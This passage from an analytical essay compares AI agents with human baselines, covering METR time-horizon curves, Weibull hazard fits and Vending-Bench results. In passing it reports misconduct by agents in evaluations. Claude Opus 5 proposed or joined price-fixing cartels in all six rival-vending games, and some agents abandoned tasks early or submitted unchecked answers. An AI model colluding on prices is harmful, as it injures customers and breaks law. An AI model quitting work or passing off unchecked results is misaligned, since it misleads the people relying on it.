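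Kwa and colleagues did not use the failed attempts to set the length of a task. To do so, they would have needed a great many attempts to measure how people's chance of finishing each task rises with the time they spend on it. The researchers also wanted to exclude failures that had no equivalent in a model. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored. Excluding these attempts makes sense for measuring how hard a task is, but they would be the most useful ones for studying how people fail at long solitary work.

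The payment scheme probably added to the failures. METR wanted to know how long successful attempts took, so it paid bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than other people. A contractor three hours into a task might have a one in four chance of finishing it in the next five hours, while another task offers an even chance of success in two hours. If the bonuses are equal, switching pays five times as much per hour on average. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on.

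When the researchers scored the people as if they were a model, the 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours on each task. They consider the result artificially low and mostly blame the incentives, which is plausible, although nobody has measured how much the incentives mattered. Reviewers of the recordings also saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of these people's ability, though it may fairly describe their performance under that payment scheme.

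Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who works for six hours without success has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took failed attempts into account and found that models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The treatment of failures therefore affects estimates of how long a task an agent can do much more than estimates of the speed of progress.

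The choice of people can matter even more. On a few real faults in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR's task lengths are closer to the time a new hire would need, so a person who has run the mug shop for a month might need far less than an hour for its "one-hour" tasks.

### How often agents and people abandon a task

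Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs by two older models. They judged that GPT-4 had abandoned the task prematurely in 8 of 31 failures and o1 in 16 of 32. They did not sort the human failures in the same way, so the figures can't show whether agents abandon tasks more often than people do.

The category also covers more than giving up. It includes agents that submitted a nonsensical answer halfway through and agents that submitted a reasonable answer without checking it. This may be why the share is so much higher than the 2.7% that Rahman and colleagues found, although their figure is a share of all mistakes rather than of failed runs.

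The rise from GPT-4 to o1 is weak evidence that newer agents gave up more readily. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it could do more of the easy ones. Repeated failed actions accounted for only 2 of the o1 agents' failures, compared with 12 for GPT-4.

Some of the contractors' failures would presumably fall into the same category. But a contractor who submits a quick guess may be moving on to a task that pays better, in which case the failure would only look like the agent's. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, so if it still has the recordings, someone could sort the human failures into the same categories without paying for new attempts.

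### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple account of how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, based on a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, an agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours, measured in human working time, completes half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. The hazard rate could be constant if a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed and agents rarely repair a step that has gone wrong.

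Ord thought that a constant hazard fitted the models roughly as well as METR's curve, though he made no formal statistical comparison. It didn't fit people, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would therefore predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but METR's human curve was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but warned that the difference could come from averaging people with different abilities.

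In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard change. Written in terms of the 50% horizon T, it is:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant. A k above 1 means it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and a k below 1 means it falls. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption of a constant hazard. Most models had a k of about 0.6, which changed little as they improved over the years, while people had a k of about 0.37.

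If people and models both have a 50% horizon of two hours, a 16-hour task is eight times that horizon. People would succeed at it 22% of the time (8^0.37 = 2.16, and 0.5^2.16 = 0.22), and models 9% of the time (8^0.6 = 3.48, and 0.5^3.48 = 0.09).

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 58% |
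| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

People do better than models on the long tasks and worse on the short ones. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the hazard by about 24% for models and 35% for people.

On this curve, experienced professionals fail 27% of the time on 15-minute tasks. A lack of the right expertise or a hasty guess seems a much better explanation than a loss of stamina. Such failures can happen on tasks of any length. They lower people's success on short tasks and so make the rest of the curve look flatter.

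The ends of the curve are unreliable. Taken literally, the human curve in the table predicts 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. For models, Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The curves compare separate tasks of different lengths, using only whether each attempt succeeded in the end. A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that people become less likely to fail as they work through a long task. That pattern would be the opposite of what happens on a watch, where people get worse as time passes.

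A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard by itself. In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks at every length are easy, such as converting files, and half are hard, such as tracing an intermittent fault. The agent doesn't tire, settle in or learn during a task, and its hazard is constant on each kind, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones.

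| Task length | Routine tasks | Puzzling tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 71% | 85% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 6% | 49% |
| 16 hours | 50% | Almost 0% | 25% |

In the last column, the agent's success falls very slowly as tasks get longer, and on 16-hour tasks it does slightly better than the people in the previous table. From this column alone, its chance of failing in the next half hour would seem to drop from 26% at the start to about 2% after four hours. This apparent drop doesn't come from any change in the agent. It appears because nearly all the agent's successes on longer tasks are on routine ones, where its chance of failing was always low.

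METR's tasks seem to be mixed in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at that length therefore depends more on which tasks are in the set than on the agent's luck on any one of them.

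Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming an even rise. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model's success would therefore fall slowly between 2 and 30 minutes regardless of how it handled long work, and this could also affect an estimate of k.

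The human curve also pools many people, while each model has its own curve. Even if each person's hazard were constant, the group's hazard would appear to fall as tasks got longer, because weaker people would fail most of the longer tasks and most of the successes would come from stronger people. If METR's better contractors also tended to take the harder tasks, the human curve would be flatter still. ErnestScribbler raises that possibility but couldn't test it without more data from METR.

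Better recovery from mistakes is only one of several possible explanations for the gap between 0.37 and 0.6. I think it is a reasonable guess, given how poorly agents recover when they get no signal that something is wrong. But the curves can't confirm it, and they provide no evidence about attention.

A better test would repeat one task many times and record when each attempt went wrong. Forty copies of the same agent could each run the mug shop, and a log could record the day each one stopped checking. This would remove differences between tasks and between workers. Forty human clerks would still differ from each other, so if fewer of them stopped checking in week four than in week one, the most likely reason might be that the least patient had already stopped.

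### The task length at which agents stop beating people

An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. People may succeed more or less often than that on tasks of the same length, so the horizon doesn't show whether the agent does better than a person. One alternative is to plot success rate against task length for both the agent and METR's contractors and find where the curves cross. The agent is more reliable than the contractors only on tasks shorter than the length where they cross.

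For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes and β is about 0.84. For the contractors, h is 98 minutes and β is about 0.56. The curves cross where (t/137)^0.84 equals (t/98)^0.56, at about 270 minutes, or 4.5 hours. At that length, both succeed about 36% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore ahead of the contractors even on tasks well beyond its own 50% horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the method gives a strange crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, because the model's curve lies above the contractors' and is almost parallel to it. In effect, Opus 4.5 beat METR's existing testers at every practical task length.

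That result depends heavily on how well the testers did. Their curve puts their chance of success on 16-hour tasks at 22%, compared with about 33% for Opus 4.5. If better-paid people succeeded on half of those tasks, and their curve differed only in steepness, Opus 4.5 would fall behind them on tasks longer than 36 minutes. Nobody has measured this stronger baseline, but it isn't far-fetched, because the testers were professionals whose pay encouraged them to leave early. Without a better human baseline, we can't say whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of people on tasks of nearly every length or only on short ones.

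The crossing point is also sensitive to β, which is hard to estimate for a single model. METR found in March 2026 that curves with the same β for every model predicted success on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate β for each model. So the human-like slope of Opus 4.5 may be partly noise. On Hamilton's Weibull curve, Opus 4.5 had a k similar to other models', which puzzled Ord, who had expected a more human-like value.

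I still think the crossing point is worth calculating, because it compares an agent with people instead of with an arbitrary 50%. But the calculation should use people who had a reason to keep working. We also can't substitute the contractors' results for those of clerks in the mug shop, who would be doing a dull job they already knew how to do.

### Longer tasks and fewer measured human times

As models have improved, METR has had to rely on tasks that few people have completed under timed conditions. The original paper used researchers' estimates of task length for 21 of 169 tasks. By March 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Its analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. METR hadn't yet found a way to include the people who failed.

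Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have human times that were guessed rather than measured. Cotra, who works at METR, counted only 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower this figure by 25% to 40% on its usual curve, but stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

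The fitted curve can also give odd results near the upper limit of the task lengths. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few surprising failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too flat. If people's occasional failures on short tasks flatten their curve in the same way, their success on long tasks may be lower than the curve implies.

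METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. A one-hour repair is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces that a team could share. An agent that reliably finished each piece and kept good records might then complete a project of almost any length, although Cotra suspects that some understanding of the whole would be lost in the handovers.

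The latest update, of 20 November 2026, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

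Newsroom America also describes the human times for the added long tasks as estimates. An estimate can place a task on METR's scale, but it isn't a record of people trying the task, so it can't show how many would have finished or given up partway through.

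## How a matched baseline would change the conclusions of a trial

Vending-Bench includes a record of only one person doing the agent's task, for five hours. Backlund and Petersson still expect people to vary much less than models and hardly ever to go bankrupt. They begin their paper by asking why such capable models haven't become "digital co-workers", and take up a suggestion from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models lack long-term coherence. That explanation depends on their expectation about people, since it works only if people have the coherence that models lack. If people running a vending machine alone also failed to stay coherent, something else would have to explain why employers hire them and not the agents.

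### One person for five hours

The human participant ended with $844.05 after 67 simulated days and 344 sales. The participant ranked third by average net worth, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and first by worst result, but each model had five runs and the participant had one. If a person and a model were equally good and equally erratic, the person's single run would beat the worst of the model's five runs five times out of six.

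Backlund and Petersson give two reasons to expect people to vary less than models. Every model went bankrupt in some runs, and the human participant, when asked, thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played.

The bankruptcies are hard to find in the published results. Sonnet's worst run, apparently the one with the email to the FBI, ended solvent with $476, the starting $500 less twelve daily fees. Net worth includes both cash and stock, so agents in other runs may have run out of cash while still holding stock. But many of the failures look more like abandoned businesses than insolvent ones.

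The participant's forecast is weak evidence too. It came from someone who had just done well for five hours, and it was about bankruptcy, which is only one way to fail. A person could stay solvent for months after they stopped restocking the machine. The forecast also covers repeated attempts by one person, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between people, who can differ as widely as the drone operators did.

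A single run always looks consistent because its average and minimum are the same. The published results for Gemini 2.0 Pro list identical averages and minimums ($273.70 and 118 sales), as if only one run had counted. By that measure, the model was as steady as the person. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts to paranoia* mentions that the human result came from a single trial, but still contrasts the person's "steady performance" with the models' enormous variance.

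The published table can also mislead readers about how long the person kept making sales. Under "days until sales stop" it lists 67 for the person, fewer than for Sonnet (102) or even GPT-4o mini (71). But the person was still selling on day 67, when the session ended. This makes it what statisticians call a censored observation, and 67 is only a lower bound.

The run therefore can't show that people avoid a late decline. It stopped before day 102, the average day on which the best model stopped selling, and well before about day 120, when all the models began using their tools less. The person took about four and a half minutes per simulated day, and at that pace would have reached day 102 after 7.6 hours, day 120 after nine hours and the end of a year after 27. Another four hours might therefore have been enough to show whether the person declined too.

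Stopping early also made the person's final figure look worse. The person gained about $5.10 per simulated day, while o3-mini gained about $4.70, even counting only the days before its sales stopped. So o3-mini's slightly higher final figure probably reflects a longer run more than better trading.

### What the run does support

Many agents failed long before a late decline could have begun. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days, without a single sale, and Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 days. The person also had to order goods, wait for them and get them into the machine. They may have tried to stock something too early, but if they did, their sales continued.

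Monotony is an unlikely cause of these early failures. At their usual pace, the person would reach day 18 after about 80 minutes. People can lose concentration in that time, but they would then be more likely to overlook a delivery email than to decide that the business had collapsed. The agents had also done little repetitive work before they misread their first deliveries.

That argument rests mainly on the timing of the failures, and the person's success adds little to it. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs. A person with the same chance of success would succeed in a single run 60% of the time, so one good run can't show that people are more reliable than Sonnet. The contrast with Gemini 1.5 Flash is somewhat better evidence, since a person with its success rate would succeed only 20% of the time.

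The person's methods may be more informative than the score. The person wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which they would need again. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, and never reread the summaries. Backlund and Petersson found that GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history, and they credit people with a "remarkable ability to filter out what is important". One participant is too few to establish that, but it would be easy to test whether agents do better with notes like the person's.

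The person wasn't an ideal trader either. They negotiated prices, tried a wide range of goods and searched for past sales figures but, unlike Sonnet, didn't notice that sales were better on certain days of the week.

### The $63,000 target

The $63,000 human figure for Vending-Bench 2 is Andon Labs' estimate for a full year, so it must be based on a player who finds good suppliers, sets sensible prices and keeps doing both throughout. It can't measure how many people would manage that, or how many would lose interest partway through the year.

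Epoch AI still concludes from it that top models "capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, earned about a quarter of the target, but no skilled person's performance is on record. To reach $63,000 from $500, a player would have to make about $171 a day from the first day, when the machine is empty. Astra made about $41 a day. The only person to play the earlier version made about $5 a day, though the rules and scoring have changed too much for a direct comparison.

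Allowing for people who give up would lower the target only modestly. Suppose every person found the good strategy, but a quarter of them gave up halfway through the year and earned half as much. The average would be about $55,000, still more than three times Astra's score. Giving up would have to be very common to close the gap by itself. It is much less certain that ordinary people would find the strategy.

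The gap also isn't evidence that current agents lack endurance. The top models keep a steady pace all year, and according to Andon Labs they do well partly because they find good prices. An agent can overpay for cola every day for a year without its performance declining.

### What a matched study could find

A matched study of the vending machine task would need to run past day 120, preferably for the full year. People would get the same warning that the agent gets in its prompt, that the company will provide no help or support. The experimenters would also have to decide how much people should know beforehand. The original human participant was new to the task, but 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. People could read the paper too, or both people and agents could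 play a new simulation that no model has seen described.

The table assumes that the agents decline during the trial, and shows what each human result would then suggest.

| What people do | Capability | Harness design | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline as agents do | No sign of a weakness peculiar to machines, though the causes may differ | Try what helps people, such as shorter stints and a daily list of missed orders | Leave neither alone with the job for that long |
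| Decline later | Agents last less long on this job | Start a fresh context before the usual point of decline | Use agents alone only for short stints |
| Decline but recover | Agents are worse at getting back on track | Show the agent the true state of the business, and test a restart | Have someone look in often enough to restart it |
| Do not decline | The failure is probably specific to the model or its harness | Vary the harness to find out which | Prefer a person for solitary work until a fix has passed the same trial |

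If people decline later than agents, the difference may depend on whether it is measured in days or messages. Suppose agents slow down on day 120 and people on day 180, but people use half as many messages per day. People then declined later in days but after fewer messages. The experimenters should choose the main measure before they see the results.

Comparisons of recovery should also account for rest. A person who stops restocking on Tuesday afternoon and starts again on Wednesday morning has had a night's sleep. The closest equivalent for an agent is a fresh context. If people recover only overnight, and agents recover when the harness gives them a fresh context, the difference in recovery would be due more to a fault in the schedule than to a human talent for recovery.

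Even the result in the last row wouldn't show that people never decline, because a small group could have no failures even if the true failure rate were fairly high. But it would make the paper's explanation for the shortage of digital co-workers much more convincing.

A matched baseline might show that people decline over a long task while the best current models don't. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to allow for human fatigue, and note that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. They had in mind programs such as pedestrian detectors, which can treat each picture separately. An agent carries its earlier work along as text, so its performance can change. But if people declined over a simulated year and the top models still didn't, a lone agent would be more consistent than a person, though it might still trade less well.

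A matched human group would also help readers interpret newer results, such as the losses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench. Faisal reports that the rules required each business to deliver within 24 hours and to sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Many people given $1,000 and the same rules would probably lose money too, so the losses alone don't show that the agents did worse than people would. Individual results are also noisy. About half of what Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses lost came from one that sold funeral programmes.

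### Which human standard to use

Advocates of matched baselines argue that unmatched ones make humans look steadier than they are. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues more generally that poor performance on a test can hide real competence. For example, babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but that may only show poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

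Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In one experiment, people saw patterns that look like noise but that an image classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People wouldn't naturally describe the patterns that way, but when they had to choose from the classifier's list of labels, they agreed with it more often than they would have by chance. Part of the apparent difference between people and the machine therefore arose because the machine was limited to that list.

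Matching can also confirm a difference. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, in case chimpanzees fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, and this failure was more informative because his vocal tract couldn't explain it. Similarly, if people succeed under the same conditions in which an agent fails, a matched baseline could show that the conditions alone don't explain the agent's failure.

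Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* that comparisons often rely on an inflated picture of people, a bias Buckner named "anthropofabulation". In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, for example, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human ability didn't depend on such support. Someone who treats a fresh volunteer's performance over five hours as typical of a year's work may be making the same mistake.

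Buckner also points out that people can look odd from outside. Some players of the video game Fallout 4 spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues because each one earned a few experience points. People usually conclude that the designers got the rewards wrong, not that the players can't understand a goal. An agent that wins a business contest by selling nothing might deserve the same interpretation.

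These arguments have limits here. Firestone wrote mainly about image recognition, and Buckner set language aside, so neither was discussing agents that run shops. In a long job, much of what the employer is paying for is performance, as well as competence. If a clerk knows how to open the order page but stops doing it, the customers still don't get their mugs. Matching conditions also doesn't prevent the opposite bias, in which people read human feelings into a machine. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of a monkey that seems to be smiling happily but is terrified.

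Others argue that safety needs an absolute limit, however well or badly people perform. Suppose an agent watches the temperature of a clinic's vaccine fridge at night and misses 6% of serious faults, while people working alone miss 10%. The agent has beaten its matched baseline, but the clinic may not be able to accept a miss rate above 1%. Misconduct is an even clearer case. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games against rival vending machines. Human traders fix prices too, but the agent's price-fixing would be unacceptable however often they did it.

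Supporters of matched baselines can accept all this. Firestone separates the question of whether machines resemble people from the engineering goal of building them, and Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines. Supporters could add that someone still has to choose the limit, and that a limit nobody can meet may keep a worse arrangement in place. If the clinic rejects the agent and goes back to a lone night porter who misses 10%, its patients are worse off.

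Another argument for a stricter standard is that copies of one model can fail together. Suppose 100 mug shops each employ a clerk with a 5% chance of stopping in a given month. If the clerks are independent, about five will stop, and the chance that 20 or more do is about one in ten million. If the shops instead use 100 copies of one agent that all misread the same change to the order page, and that change has a 5% chance of happening in a given month, there is a 5% chance that every shop stops at once. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a delivery company or a regulator would care a great deal about the risk of losing all the shops together.

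The evidence for such joint failures is weaker than the argument implies. The delivery mistake that derailed most of the vending-machine agents shows a shared weakness, but it doesn't show that copies fail at the same time. Sonnet's five runs had the same starting conditions, and only some collapsed. People can also fail together, for instance when a whole office follows a mistaken memo. Still, it seems sensible to assume that copies are less independent than people until someone has tested many copies with the same fault.

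Employers already use shifts and supervisors, so critics can also object that a study of people alone for 40 days measures a job that no sensible employer would offer. The study could answer this by giving the agent shifts and supervision too. GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees for a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, so a second agent to check the first would often be affordable. If a worker and a checker each miss 10% of problems independently, only 1% get past both, but 10% still do if the checker is a copy that misses exactly the same problems. An owner who wants to replace a staffed shop should therefore test the agent and its checker together, ideally with a different model or a person as the checker.

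A matched baseline shows whether the agent failed because of the job or because of its own shortcomings. An absolute limit helps decide whether anyone should rely on the agent for that job, and a comparison with a staffed shop helps decide whether it should replace the present arrangement. The mug shop's owner could reasonably conclude that the agent did no worse than people would have done under the same conditions, and still stop using it.

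A matched baseline would also make a poor permanent pass mark, because human scores depend on the conditions of the test. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on abstract reasoning puzzles, notes that its average scores might have been different if it had paid only for correct answers, set tighter time limits or recruited from a broader population. Clerks' scores could shift in the same way. If a raise of five dollars an hour kept more clerks checking the order page, an agent that had matched them before the raise could fall below the human standard without having changed.
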